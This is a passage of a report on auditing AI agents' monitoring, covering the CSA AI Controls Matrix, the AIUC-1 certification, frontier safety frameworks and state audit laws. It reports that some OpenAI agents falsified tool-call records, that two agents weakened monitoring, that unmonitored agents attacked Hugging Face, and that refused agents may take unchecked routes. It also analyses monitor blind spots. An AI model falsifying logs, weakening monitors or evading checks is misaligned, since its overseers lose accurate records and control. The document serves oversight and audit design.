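The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a catalogue of controls called the AI Controls Matrix, with instructions for auditors. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) apply to companies that use AI services, such as the refund company, and are much more detailed than the ISO clauses and the SOC 2 criteria.

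Under LOG-07, auditors ask which events the company logs, whether these include failures as well as successes, and whether the company reviews the list at least once a year. The example events include sign-ins, model requests and responses, and prompt injections, but not tool calls. However, under another control, LOG-16, auditors check that outputs that trigger actions are traceable. Under LOG-09, they sample trails of user interactions to see whether the records are complete.

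LOG-05 is the closest match to CC7.2 and CC7.3. Auditors ask how the company defines normal behaviour, which rules detect departures from it and how often it revises the thresholds. They also inspect evidence that staff reviewed anomalies and acted in time. OpenAI's decision to let the run continue after the 27 June alert would be hard to assess, because the guidelines don't help an auditor decide whether it was "appropriate" action.

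LOG-14 covers failures of the monitoring system itself. Auditors check whether the system detects dropped events, whether a fallback exists and whether the accountable person learns of a failure immediately. These checks could expose the week in December when the refund monitor failed open. Under one item, auditors also look for evidence that the company regularly tests its anomaly detection. This is the closest the logging section comes to addressing the miss rate, but the item doesn't specify what the tests should measure or what result would be good enough.

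The logging guidelines list most of these steps under "Inquiring with Control Owners" and "Inspecting Records and Documents". They have no heading for running the control again, which the PCAOB ranks as stronger evidence than either. For the checks on inputs and outputs (AIS-09 and AIS-10), auditors confirm that the company has people attack its own safeguards and acts on the findings, which they can do without attacking the safeguards themselves.

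The guidelines for agents are less detailed. Under AIS-11, which covers security boundaries for agents, auditors check for a usage policy, staff training, approval of agent tools and monitoring of their use. IAM-18 restricts an agent to the tools it needs, so its audit questions should cover, for example, why a refund agent has a command line. Instead they concern users' consent preferences, identity mapping and anonymisation, apparently because of an editing error. An auditor who followed them could pass an organisation on IAM-18 without checking any tool permissions.

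### Do these audits reward paperwork?

Dhiman describes critics of the EU AI Act who argue, among other things, that the law relies more on procedural conformity than on substantive, ongoing assessment. The objection applies at least as well to ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2. The refund company chose its own scope, risk limit, metrics and controls. The ISO auditor then faulted it for a missing test record but overlooked 52 attempts a year that never reached the monitor. A company can also buy templates for most of the documents. The AICPA's inquiry into allegations about a compliance vendor suggests that the profession itself worries about audits that don't meet its standards.

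Defenders of process audits can reply that the second stage of an ISO audit and a Type 2 report test whether a process runs. A miss rate measured in March is of little use in December if an engineer has switched the monitor to fail-open or nobody reads the alerts. An auditor who samples alerts and configuration changes over six months has a fair chance of detecting both problems, which a laboratory test of the monitor would miss. The missing monthly test also matters because the company didn't know its miss rate that month.

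Which side is right depends mostly on how specific the controls are. Suppose somebody replaces the refund monitor with a program that allows every call and logs it. If the company's control is "the monitor runs and the security team reviews its logs each quarter", the audit could still find no problem. If the control is "each month we submit 40 harmful refunds, and no more than 4 get through", the company will discover the replacement within a month, and so will an auditor who inspects the results. Either control could support the same certificate. A customer can tell which one a company uses by reading its SOC 2 Type 2 report, which describes the auditor's tests, or by asking a certified company for its ISO/IEC 42001 clause 9.1 results.

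Critics still have a good argument that the incentives favor vague controls, because companies write their own controls and specific promises are easier to break. A company that commits to monthly tests and misses one may get an exception or a nonconformity, while a company that never promised tests gets a clean result. Customers make this worse if they reject every supplier whose report contains an exception. The easiest way for a supplier to avoid the exception next year is to make its control less specific, for example by deleting the word "every".

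## The AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires outside experts to test a certified agent's tool calls every three months. ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 have no such requirement, so AIUC-1 comes closer to measuring what a monitor stops, although buyers may never see the test results.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup that sells certification and insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. AIUC reproduced the standard's 15 July 2026 release in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation. That release has 51 active requirements in six domains: data and privacy (8), security (10), safety (12), reliability (4), accountability (15) and society (2). The main requirements on tool calls are in the reliability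 domain.

AIUC revises the text roughly every quarter and keeps the current version in an online registry, so a later release may already have replaced July's. Under an earlier version of requirement C001, which myctrl.tools' *Define AI risk taxonomy* reproduces, companies had to include tool calls in their list of risks. The July text requires only a list based on what the system can do and where it is used. AIUC has also renumbered the logging controls, so E015.2, which used to cover log storage, now covers records of the agent's actions. Buyers should therefore cite a control with its release date.

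The requirement to record where data is processed (E011) would suit almost any cloud software, so the security newsletter Resilient Cyber goes too far in arguing that every requirement addresses a risk that is unique to agents or much greater with them. But the requirements on tool calls address matters that ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 leave to the company.

### Four requirements for tool calls

Each requirement has core controls, which a company should have, and most also have supplemental controls, which it may add. The four below matter most for monitoring tool calls.

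| Requirement | What has to happen | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C001, risk taxonomy | The company lists its risks and grades their severity | The list, and notes or a change log from quarterly reviews |
| D003, unsafe tool calls | The company restricts, caps and logs tool calls | Permission and validation settings, limits, tool-call records |
| D004, third-party testing | Outside experts test tool calls at least every three months | A report with the risks tested, the method, the findings, and fixes with timelines |
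| E015, activity logs | The company records the system's activity and stores the logs | Logging settings or sample entries, and settings for retention and access |

AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as an example of how D003 and D004 fit together. Under D003, the company would restrict the refund agent to approved functions, validate the arguments before a call runs, and limit the amount or number of refunds. Under D004, an outside tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions beyond its scope.

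Human approval of sensitive calls is supplemental under D003, and a hook that checks each call against a written policy before it runs is supplemental under a neighbouring requirement, B006. A company could probably satisfy the core of D003 with a list of permitted tools and a cap of 200. The refund of 127 for order 4821 would pass both checks, even though the goods hadn't come back.

D003 gives "tracking all tool calls" as an example of good logging but doesn't list what each entry must contain. According to myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, E015 adds inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata, and a typical sample entry shows a timestamp, the input, the output and the user's actions. A log could contain all of these without showing whether an allowed refund was paid.

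AIUC recommended a better list of log fields to the FSB. It includes the parameters and result of each tool call, the permissions the agent used, the outcome of any policy check, human approvals and overrides, and the consequences of the action. AIUC would do well to add these fields to E015 so that an investigator could tell a refund that was only permitted from one that was completed.

AIUC prefers execution records to the model's written reasoning, which it regards as an unverified explanation. METR's findings at OpenAI complicate this, since some agents there falsified tool-call records but did not show a similar tendency to disguise their reasoning. Execution records are better evidence only if they are written by software the agent can't reach. Yet in the version of the standard that myctrl.tools reproduces, protection against tampering is supplemental. Even when a company adds this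 protection, it reveals only removed or reordered entries. It can't reveal an action that was never logged, such as a refund sent from the command line, because that leaves no gap in the sequence.

C001 affects the tests because under D004 the testers base their scope and methods on the company's own list of risks. The company can't leave out tool calls altogether, since D004 lists three ways they go wrong. But it could leave out refunds split across several accounts, and the testers might then never test for them. According to myctrl.tools, the quarterly review records can include which categories the company added or removed, and why. A buyer should check the removed categories first, since they may be threats that the monitor can't detect.

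### UiPath's certification

UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, announced its certificate in March 2026. The auditor was Schellman, an American accounting firm that had become the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor a month earlier. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

The company and its assessors first decide which agents to include. UiPath names three products: Agents, Autopilot and a tool for extracting information from documents. AIUC then gathers the company's policies, technical documents, safeguards and test procedures for a gap assessment. At the refund company, the assessment might show that nobody had limited the number of refunds per hour.

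In the second step, AIUC's team works with the company to close the gaps. In the third, AIUC attacks the agent with scenarios that cover risks such as prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe tool calls, hallucinations and harmful outputs. UiPath's products went through more than 2,000 of these scenarios.

The last stage is the audit, in which Schellman examined UiPath's policies and technical guardrails. AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the material. Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm that audits against the standard, says auditors review production code, configuration and logs. This is an advantage over an audit of written procedures alone, because an auditor who checks the live configuration has a good chance of noticing that nobody loaded a policy file, the mistake Microsoft warns about. B006 also calls for restricting an agent to approved services, which gives the auditor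 a reason to ask why a refund agent can reach the payment service from a command line.

Four to eight weeks is a short time to judge whether a control keeps working. An audit in March would probably not reveal that the refund monitor failed open for a week the previous December. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter and reassesses the company every year, but a tester would notice a monitor that fails open under load only if the test fell in a busy period.

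Agents also change between tests. A company that ships a new version every two weeks releases about six per quarter. Under E004 and C002, it has to decide which changes need formal approval and test those internally before release. AIUC gives a 10% change in evaluation results as an example of a change that needs approval, but it isn't clear whether this means a relative change or a change in percentage points. If the monitor used to miss 10% of harmful calls, a relative increase of 10% would raise the miss rate to 11%, while an increase of ten percentage points would raise it to 20%.

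### No published pass mark

Under D003 and D004, the company must have its agent tested, document the findings and track the fixes, but neither requirement sets a maximum share of harmful calls that may get through. In AIUC's refund example, the report records the acceptance criteria, findings, retests and residual risk, and the financial institution decides whether that risk is acceptable. Two agents could therefore be certified against very different criteria.

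Companies' announcements don't supply the missing information. UiPath gives the number of scenarios but not how many its products failed. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to audit firms, refers to "thousands of adversarial scenarios" and directs readers to its online trust centre. In November BlackLine announced that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026). UiPath and Fieldguide had earlier been the first to earn it in their own categories.

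The number of scenarios tested does not show how often the agents failed. If UiPath's 2,000 scenarios were spread evenly over three products and the five risks that Schellman names, each product faced about 133 scenarios involving unsafe tool calls. With no failures in 133 independent scenarios, the true failure rate would be below about 2.2% at 95% confidence. With 20 failures, it would be around 15%. UiPath could have published the same announcement in either case, as long as it fixed what the testers found.

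D004 tests the whole agent, so even a published failure rate could obscure the monitor's miss rate, as with the screening agent. If testers try 200 times to obtain an improper refund, the model might refuse 190 times and propose a harmful call in the other 10, of which the monitor stops 7. The system then fails in 3 of 200 attempts (1.5%), although the monitor misses 3 of the 10 harmful calls it sees (30%). Ten calls are far too few to measure a miss rate, since the Wilson interval runs from about 11% to 60%. Testers could get a firmer figure by sending a few hundred harmful calls straight to the monitor, but D004 doesn't specifically require this. One supplemental control under B005 mentions false positives and false negatives, but only for filters on incoming text.

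The standard gives companies a reason to keep such figures private. A core control under B003 is to document limits on releasing technical information, and AIUC lists "performance metrics" as an example. The concern is reasonable, because an attacker who knows that a monitor can't read text inside images can hide the attack in an image. But a company could also cite B003 to refuse a customer who asks for a monitor's miss rate. E017, which covers documenting a system's properties for outsiders, is optional.

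SOC 2's restricted reports offer a workable model, and a buyer of a certified agent could ask for the latest D004 report on the same terms. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. This matters most for customers who connect the agent to their own payment service, which AIUC's testers may never have tried. AIUC likewise tells the FSB that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular use is properly configured.

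### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the financial crisis of 2008. The essay adds that the company under review chooses its own auditor. It also chooses what to have certified, because the standard doesn't define "AI agent". (AIUC proposed a definition to the FSB in July, so it could easily adopt one.)

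Another problem is that, by Schellman's description of the process, the AIUC team that helps a company close its gaps belongs to the same firm that then tests the agent and issues the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers of AI management systems from advising their clients in this way. If an AIUC employee recommends a guardrail in the second week, a colleague may have to report in the fifth that it doesn't work. Using separate teams would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it.

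One reply is that an independent firm carries out the audit. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant, although the announcement of its appointment, Schellman (2026), listed "certification guidance" among its tasks. The larger difficulty is that the auditor examines policies, code, settings and logs, while AIUC runs the attacks. The auditor's independence therefore makes it more credible that the monitor exists and is switched on, but adds much less to the evidence on how often it misses attacks.

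The auditors also depend on AIUC for their accreditation. Sensiba became fully accredited in November 2026 after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a company that makes AI for customer service. Watching a real audit is a sensible way to check an auditor's competence. But firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 are accredited by bodies that neither wrote the standard nor issue the certificates, and no such body oversees AIUC. arc42's *AIUC-1* calls the standard an "(attempt of an) AI agent standard".

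Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). It could therefore provide evidence both on whether controls ran for months, from SOC 2, and on how the agent responds to attacks, from AIUC-1. It would answer the objection about AIUC's roles only if someone outside AIUC also checks the attacks.

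AIUC's founders also reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. This is a better argument than most certifiers can offer. Credit rating agencies, for example, didn't have to pay when a bond they had rated highly defaulted.

The argument holds only where AIUC insures the agent and bears a good part of the loss itself, and only for harms that lead to claims. A wrongful refund costs the insured company money, but a job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects may never find out. An insurer also needs an accurate miss rate more than a low one, because it can charge a higher premium for an agent whose monitor misses 30% of harmful calls than for one whose monitor misses 5%. Insurance gives AIUC a reason to measure miss rates accurately but little reason to publish them.

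AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the FSB and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to its own product too, because if neither AIUC's scenarios nor the companies' lists of threats include refunds split across several accounts, every refund agent it certifies may have the same untested weakness. Once AIUC has enough claims records, it could check whether agents that did better in the quarterly tests later caused smaller losses, and publish the results.

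## Safety frameworks and audits of frontier developers

The refund company probably rents the model behind its agent from one of a few developers. Those developers also run agents inside their own networks to write code, take part in tests and help train the next models. A mistake there can do far more damage than an early refund, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The developers describe their precautions, including monitoring, in documents usually called frontier safety policies or frameworks. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first pilot came that September, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

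Developers write their own safety frameworks. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law to require an independent audit of whether developers follow their frameworks. The audit requirement starts in 2028.

### Anthropic's policy and its Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in effect since July, has a table listing capability thresholds, Anthropic's plans, and its more ambitious recommendations for the industry.

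Monitoring of agents matters most at two of the thresholds. A company reaches the first when it relies heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage with irreversible effects. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to describe its monitoring practices in regular Risk Reports. A company reaches the second when models can replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or when AI dramatically speeds up AI progress. For this threshold, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI-development activities and uses AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems.

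This is a plan for a detective control, and how much the logs have to cover depends on what counts as "critical". If a developer ran 10,000 workloads a day and classed 6,000 as critical, it could fully meet the goal by logging only those 6,000. A developer could easily class a test in an isolated environment as not critical, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in such a test.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the safeguards in place, discuss their effectiveness, and estimate the remaining risk for each threat. A monitor's miss rate would belong in the discussion of effectiveness, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require one.

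Anthropic also commits to keeping its practice in line with what a report describes, or else tracking and reporting any deviations it considers noteworthy. This rule is more useful to anyone following the monitoring. If one report said that a monitor read 95% of internal agent sessions and the share later fell to 80%, a later report should mention the drop.

Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must send a report to an external reviewer only if the report covers a model past the second threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes. Reviewers get a nearly complete report, can expect answers to some questions, and have 30 days to comment. The policy doesn't give them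 the underlying logs, so they could object to a missing coverage figure but couldn't check a reported one.

A separate third party reviews Anthropic's compliance with the policy about once a year, but checks only whether the company followed the required procedures. The reviewer could therefore confirm that a Risk Report came out on time even if the monitoring described in the report had stopped working. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they "largely rely on self-reporting".

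### OpenAI's frameworks and safety cases

OpenAI's main document is its Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that a model needs at each level. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight, so it only partly covers OpenAI's internal agents.

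The Hugging Face incident made both documents out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI conceded that its rules were outdated and began to rewrite them. The company also tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems.

In its incident report from the same month, OpenAI admits that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations", which identifies a type of workload that was not monitored. This is more useful than the company's claim to monitor "a significant majority" of internal coding use, for which it gives neither a percentage nor a total.

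In September OpenAI proposed safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. The person making the case divides a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can challenge a particular step.

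If a safety case mainly claims that a developer will stop most harmful sessions before they do serious damage, it needs evidence that the monitor reads those sessions and flags the harm, and that staff act in time. If the monitor reads 99% of harmful sessions, flags 90% of those, and staff stop 80% of the flagged ones in time, the developer stops about 71% of harmful sessions. Raising coverage to 100% would increase the total to only 72%, whereas stopping 90% of the flagged sessions in time would increase it to 80%. A developer that reported only coverage, its strongest figure, would therefore omit the share of flagged sessions stopped in time, which is the figure most worth improving.

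The developer supplies both the safety case and the evidence it depends on, so someone else has to be able to inspect the logs.

### Which laws require an audit

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for such models. These duties are separate from the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the table, "audit" means an outside check on whether the developer does what the law or its own framework requires.

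| Law or code | Is an audit required? | What outsiders examine | Who they are | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No, but signatories must use outside evaluators, with exceptions | The model, through tests | Independent, qualified evaluators | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed |
| California SB 53 | No | Nothing specified | Nobody specified | The framework and transparency reports |
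| California SB 813 | No | A system's risks, if a developer hires them | Organisations designated by the state | The state's criteria for designating them |
| California AB 1405 | No, it regulates auditors | Matters within a "covered AI audit" | Registered auditors, from 2029 | Details of the auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Nothing specified | Nobody specified | The framework and transparency reports |
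| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Compliance with the law's section on frameworks | A third party with no financial interest in the developer | A summary and a redacted report |

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't oblige a developer to accept an audit.

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish a framework, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became law in September 2025, and Illinois largely followed it and the New York act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit of the developer's compliance programme.

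Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in Illinois and New York but 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If the developer's monitor misses the incident, the 72 hours may therefore not start until someone else notices it.

California's other two laws build up a supply of auditors without making developers hire them. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Developers have some reason to hire one, because in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Each organisation reports its methods to the agency and the legislature every year.

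Starting in 2029, the second law requires auditors to join a public registry before they sell or conduct the audits it covers, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor gives the report to the audited company. The summary mentions no duty to publish it, so a customer may learn who the auditor was without seeing the findings.

### What Illinois auditors will examine

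The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit duty to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. The law covers catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The harm must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

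From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. The last subject, and the most relevant to monitors of agents, is managing catastrophic risk from the internal use of models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms.

But the developer only has to describe its approach. None of the ten items requires a runtime monitor or sets a minimum for its coverage. A developer could write that it relies on network isolation and reviews agents' sessions "as appropriate", and an auditor could find it fully compliant even if nobody had reviewed a session all year.

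The audit duty begins on the same date as the framework duty or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit and no length for the period it must cover. An auditor could perhaps test a single date, as for a SOC 2 Type 1 report, and miss a gap in monitoring that had already closed.

The auditor must have employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

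The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, assess internal controls in detail, and set out the method and the kinds of information reviewed. The method is worth reading first because it should show whether the auditor started from the monitor's own log or from a list of workloads compiled independently of the monitor.

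Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. A developer can reasonably cite cybersecurity to redact details of a monitoring gap that is still open. The state is entitled only to the redacted report, so officials may not learn about the gap either.

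### Testing the claim that every workload is monitored

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted the goal of monitoring every workload connected to tools, but a goal is hard to breach. If a developer put such monitoring in its published framework as a present fact or a commitment, the Illinois law would require it to comply, and an auditor would have to check. If the developer claimed only in a blog post that it monitors every such workload, the auditor could still consider the claim under the law's ban on materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk. That ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

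An auditor would need at least these records:

- **The framework and internal rules in force during the period.** They should define "workload", "tool" and "monitored". If the rules exempt older models, "every" may already be untrue.
- **Request logs from the servers that run the models.** An agent can't act without calling a model, so these logs can play the same part as the payment ledger in the refund example. They should show which sessions had tools available.
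- **Records of every job started, with the job or person that started it.** These would reveal workloads launched by other agents, which OpenAI found running without monitoring.
- **Access records for model weights.** Someone who copies a model to another machine can run it without leaving entries in the usual request logs.
- **Credentials and network rules.** They show which workloads could reach a tool, including those whose owners had labelled them as having none.
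- **The monitor's log.** For each session it should show that the monitor received the whole record and finished reading it, with the times. A session that the monitor received and then failed to process doesn't count as monitored.
- **The history of changes to the monitor.** Two OpenAI agents weakened parts of its monitoring during ordinary coding tasks, and a log might look complete after such a change.
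- **Exemptions, alerts and staff reports.** The auditor needs to know who approved each exemption, when it expires, and whether employees had already complained about unmonitored work.

Staff reporting may be a weaker check than it appears. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported. But the law defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs agents on a custom setup may know about the gap and fall outside this definition.

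The auditor then compares the list of workloads with the monitor's log. Suppose the servers and job records show 300,000 workloads with tools over a year, and the monitor finished reading 299,700. A random sample of 60 workloads would have only about a 6% chance of including any of the 300 unmonitored ones, and a 95% chance would require a sample of roughly 3,000. Since both lists are electronic, the auditor should match all 300,000 entries instead.

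This may be awkward in practice, because the law gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit but lets the developer forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. If it does, the auditor would have to run the comparison on the developer's computers and check that the search leaves nothing out. A good auditor would also start a harmless test workload outside the standard tools and see whether it appears in the monitor's log. The law mentions access to materials but not permission to run tests, so the auditor would do well to get that permission in the contract.

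The 300 missing workloads disprove the word "every", but the developer hasn't necessarily failed the audit, because the legal test is substantial compliance and material deviations. The percentage is a poor guide to whether the gap is material, even though 99.9% sounds substantial. In a company that ran 20 million sessions, the 1,200 or so agents in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack would account for 0.006%. An auditor should therefore look at what the unmonitored workloads had in common before deciding. Three hundred short jobs that summarised documents matter much less than 300 agents looking for software vulnerabilities with access to the internet.

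If a developer fails to comply with its own framework, the Illinois attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Nobody else can sue under the Illinois act. New York also bars private lawsuits, while California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini.

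The penalty, like a SOC 2 exception, gives developers an incentive to promise less. A lawyer might well change "every workload" in a draft framework to "workloads that we consider high-risk". The law makes this slightly harder than SOC 2 does, because the developer has to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Journalists and customers could then ask why the developer had narrowed its commitment.

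### Auditing before there is a benchmark

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for company accounts, and the PCAOB's rules on sampling and evidence carry over fairly well. But no comparable standard sets how many harmful sessions a monitor may miss or which attacks a test should include. Critics can object that without such a benchmark, the result of an audit depends mostly on the auditor. One auditor might accept a monitor that misses 10 of 50 planted cases while another might reject it, and the developer could hire the more lenient one.

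An earlier draft of California's SB 813 would have created an AI Standards and Safety Commission and counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final act does neither. Applicants instead propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the state considers existing standards when it decides which applicants to designate. This allows methods to improve, but it could also lead each auditor to use a different benchmark.

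Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, but admits a similar difficulty, since companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. Safety cases have the same problem because someone has to decide when an argument is strong enough.

The case for starting with disclosure is that nobody can write a sensible benchmark without data. If developers published the number of planted cases, how testers chose them and how many the monitors missed, researchers could compare monitors and regulators could see which miss rates are achievable. Disclosure also costs less than an audit and doesn't imply that an expert has approved the result. California and New York have so far required disclosure but not audits.

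Its weakness is that readers have to trust the figures. An outsider can't tell why OpenAI's claim about its coverage of internal coding became vaguer between March and August, but an auditor with the server logs could probably find out in a few days.

The lack of agreed benchmarks is a strong objection to auditing miss rates but a weak one to auditing coverage. Auditors can check whether the monitor read a particular session, or whether the developer did what its framework describes, without an agreed standard. Most of what Illinois requires can be checked this way, so there is little reason to delay those audits until experts agree on how to test a classifier. For miss rates, disclosure is the better first step, as long as auditors check that the developer reported all its tests, not only the favorable ones. Illinois auditors could do this if the framework commits the developer to publishing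 test results, but the law doesn't require frameworks to include that commitment.

Other legislators are considering audits. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft of a federal law that would require large developers to hire verification organisations licensed by the government. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea. In Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules and promises to support state laws in the meantime.

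Developers could choose to follow a federal law instead of the Illinois one, but only if Illinois designates it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits of how developers assess catastrophic risks and report incidents, on terms at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A federal law that required only disclosure would leave the Illinois audit requirement in place unless Congress expressly overrode it.

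## Writing down detection coverage and known limitations

Auditors, regulators and certifiers each ask for some evidence about a monitor, but none requires a single record of what the monitor checks, how often it errs and what it can't catch. A company can write such a record in a few pages.

This example uses Brackwell, an invented online furniture retailer. The figures are also invented, except for the monitor's two error rates, which Anthropic published for auto mode in March 2026.

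Brackwell's agents answer customers, order stock and write code, and they make 1,000,000 tool calls a month. The monitor checks 92% of them and holds any call it flags until a person approves or rejects it. One call in 10,000 is harmful, meaning Brackwell would have refused it if somebody had known all the facts. The monitor misses 17% of the harmful calls it checks and flags 0.4% of the harmless ones.

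### One month in numbers

- Harmful calls: 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100
- Harmful calls that reach the monitor: 100 × 0.92 = 92
- Harmful calls that it flags: 92 × 0.83 = about 76
- Harmless calls that reach the monitor: 920,000 − 92 = 919,908
- False alarms: 919,908 × 0.004 = about 3,680
- Share of alerts that are real: 76 / (76 + 3,680) = about 2%

The monitor therefore catches about 76 of the 100 harmful calls. Eight of the other 24 never reach it, and it misses about 16. Reviewers find one real alert for every 48 false ones.

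Brackwell can also use these figures to decide what to improve. The monitor would catch 84 harmful calls if Brackwell halved the miss rate, and 83 if it sent every call through the monitor at the current miss rate. Rerouting calls is ordinary engineering, whereas Anthropic found no good way to reduce its classifier's misses, so Brackwell should probably start by rerouting calls.

The figure of 100 is an estimate, because nobody can count harmful calls directly. Brackwell would have to work backwards from the 76 real alerts. Dividing 76 by 0.83 gives 92 harmful calls in the checked traffic, and dividing that by 0.92 gives 100 in all. The last step assumes that harmful calls are equally common in checked and unchecked traffic.

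### When harmful calls gather in blind channels

That assumption is often wrong. Custom setups like those at OpenAI may bypass other restrictions as well as the monitor. An agent refused on one route may try another, and an attacker who knows of an unchecked route will choose it. But an unchecked agent that makes the same ten stock queries every night may be safer than average.

Let *r* be the rate of harmful calls in unchecked traffic divided by the rate in checked traffic. The share of all harmful calls that the monitor catches is then

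0.83 × 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.08*r*)

With *r* at 1, this gives the original 76%. The share falls to 58% if *r* is 5 and to 44% if *r* is 10. Even if the unchecked traffic were clean, the share would rise only to 83%. The number of alerts would be the same in every case, because alerts come only from checked traffic, so Brackwell can't tell from its dashboard which case applies.

Brackwell can learn about *r* by having people read a random sample of unchecked calls. If they read 5,000 and find none harmful, the 80,000 unchecked calls could still include up to 48 harmful ones at 95% confidence, compared with the 8 Brackwell assumed. With 48, the monitor would be catching 76 of 140 harmful calls, or 54%. Lowering the limit to 8 would require reading about 30,000 calls and finding none harmful. That would take 500 hours at a minute per call, and closing the channels would probably take less work.

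### Scope and blind channels

The record starts with a list of every route by which an agent can act.

| Channel | Calls a month | Does the monitor check them? | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service and purchasing agents, through the company gateway | 740,000 | Yes | Gateway log |
| Coding agents in the standard setup | 180,000 | Yes, but only the command itself | Model request log |
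| Overnight agents that contact the payment and stock services directly | 45,000 | No | Payment and stock ledgers |
| Coding agents in developers' custom setups | 23,000 | No | Model request log |
| A supplier's agent that books deliveries | 12,000 | No | Supplier's monthly bill |

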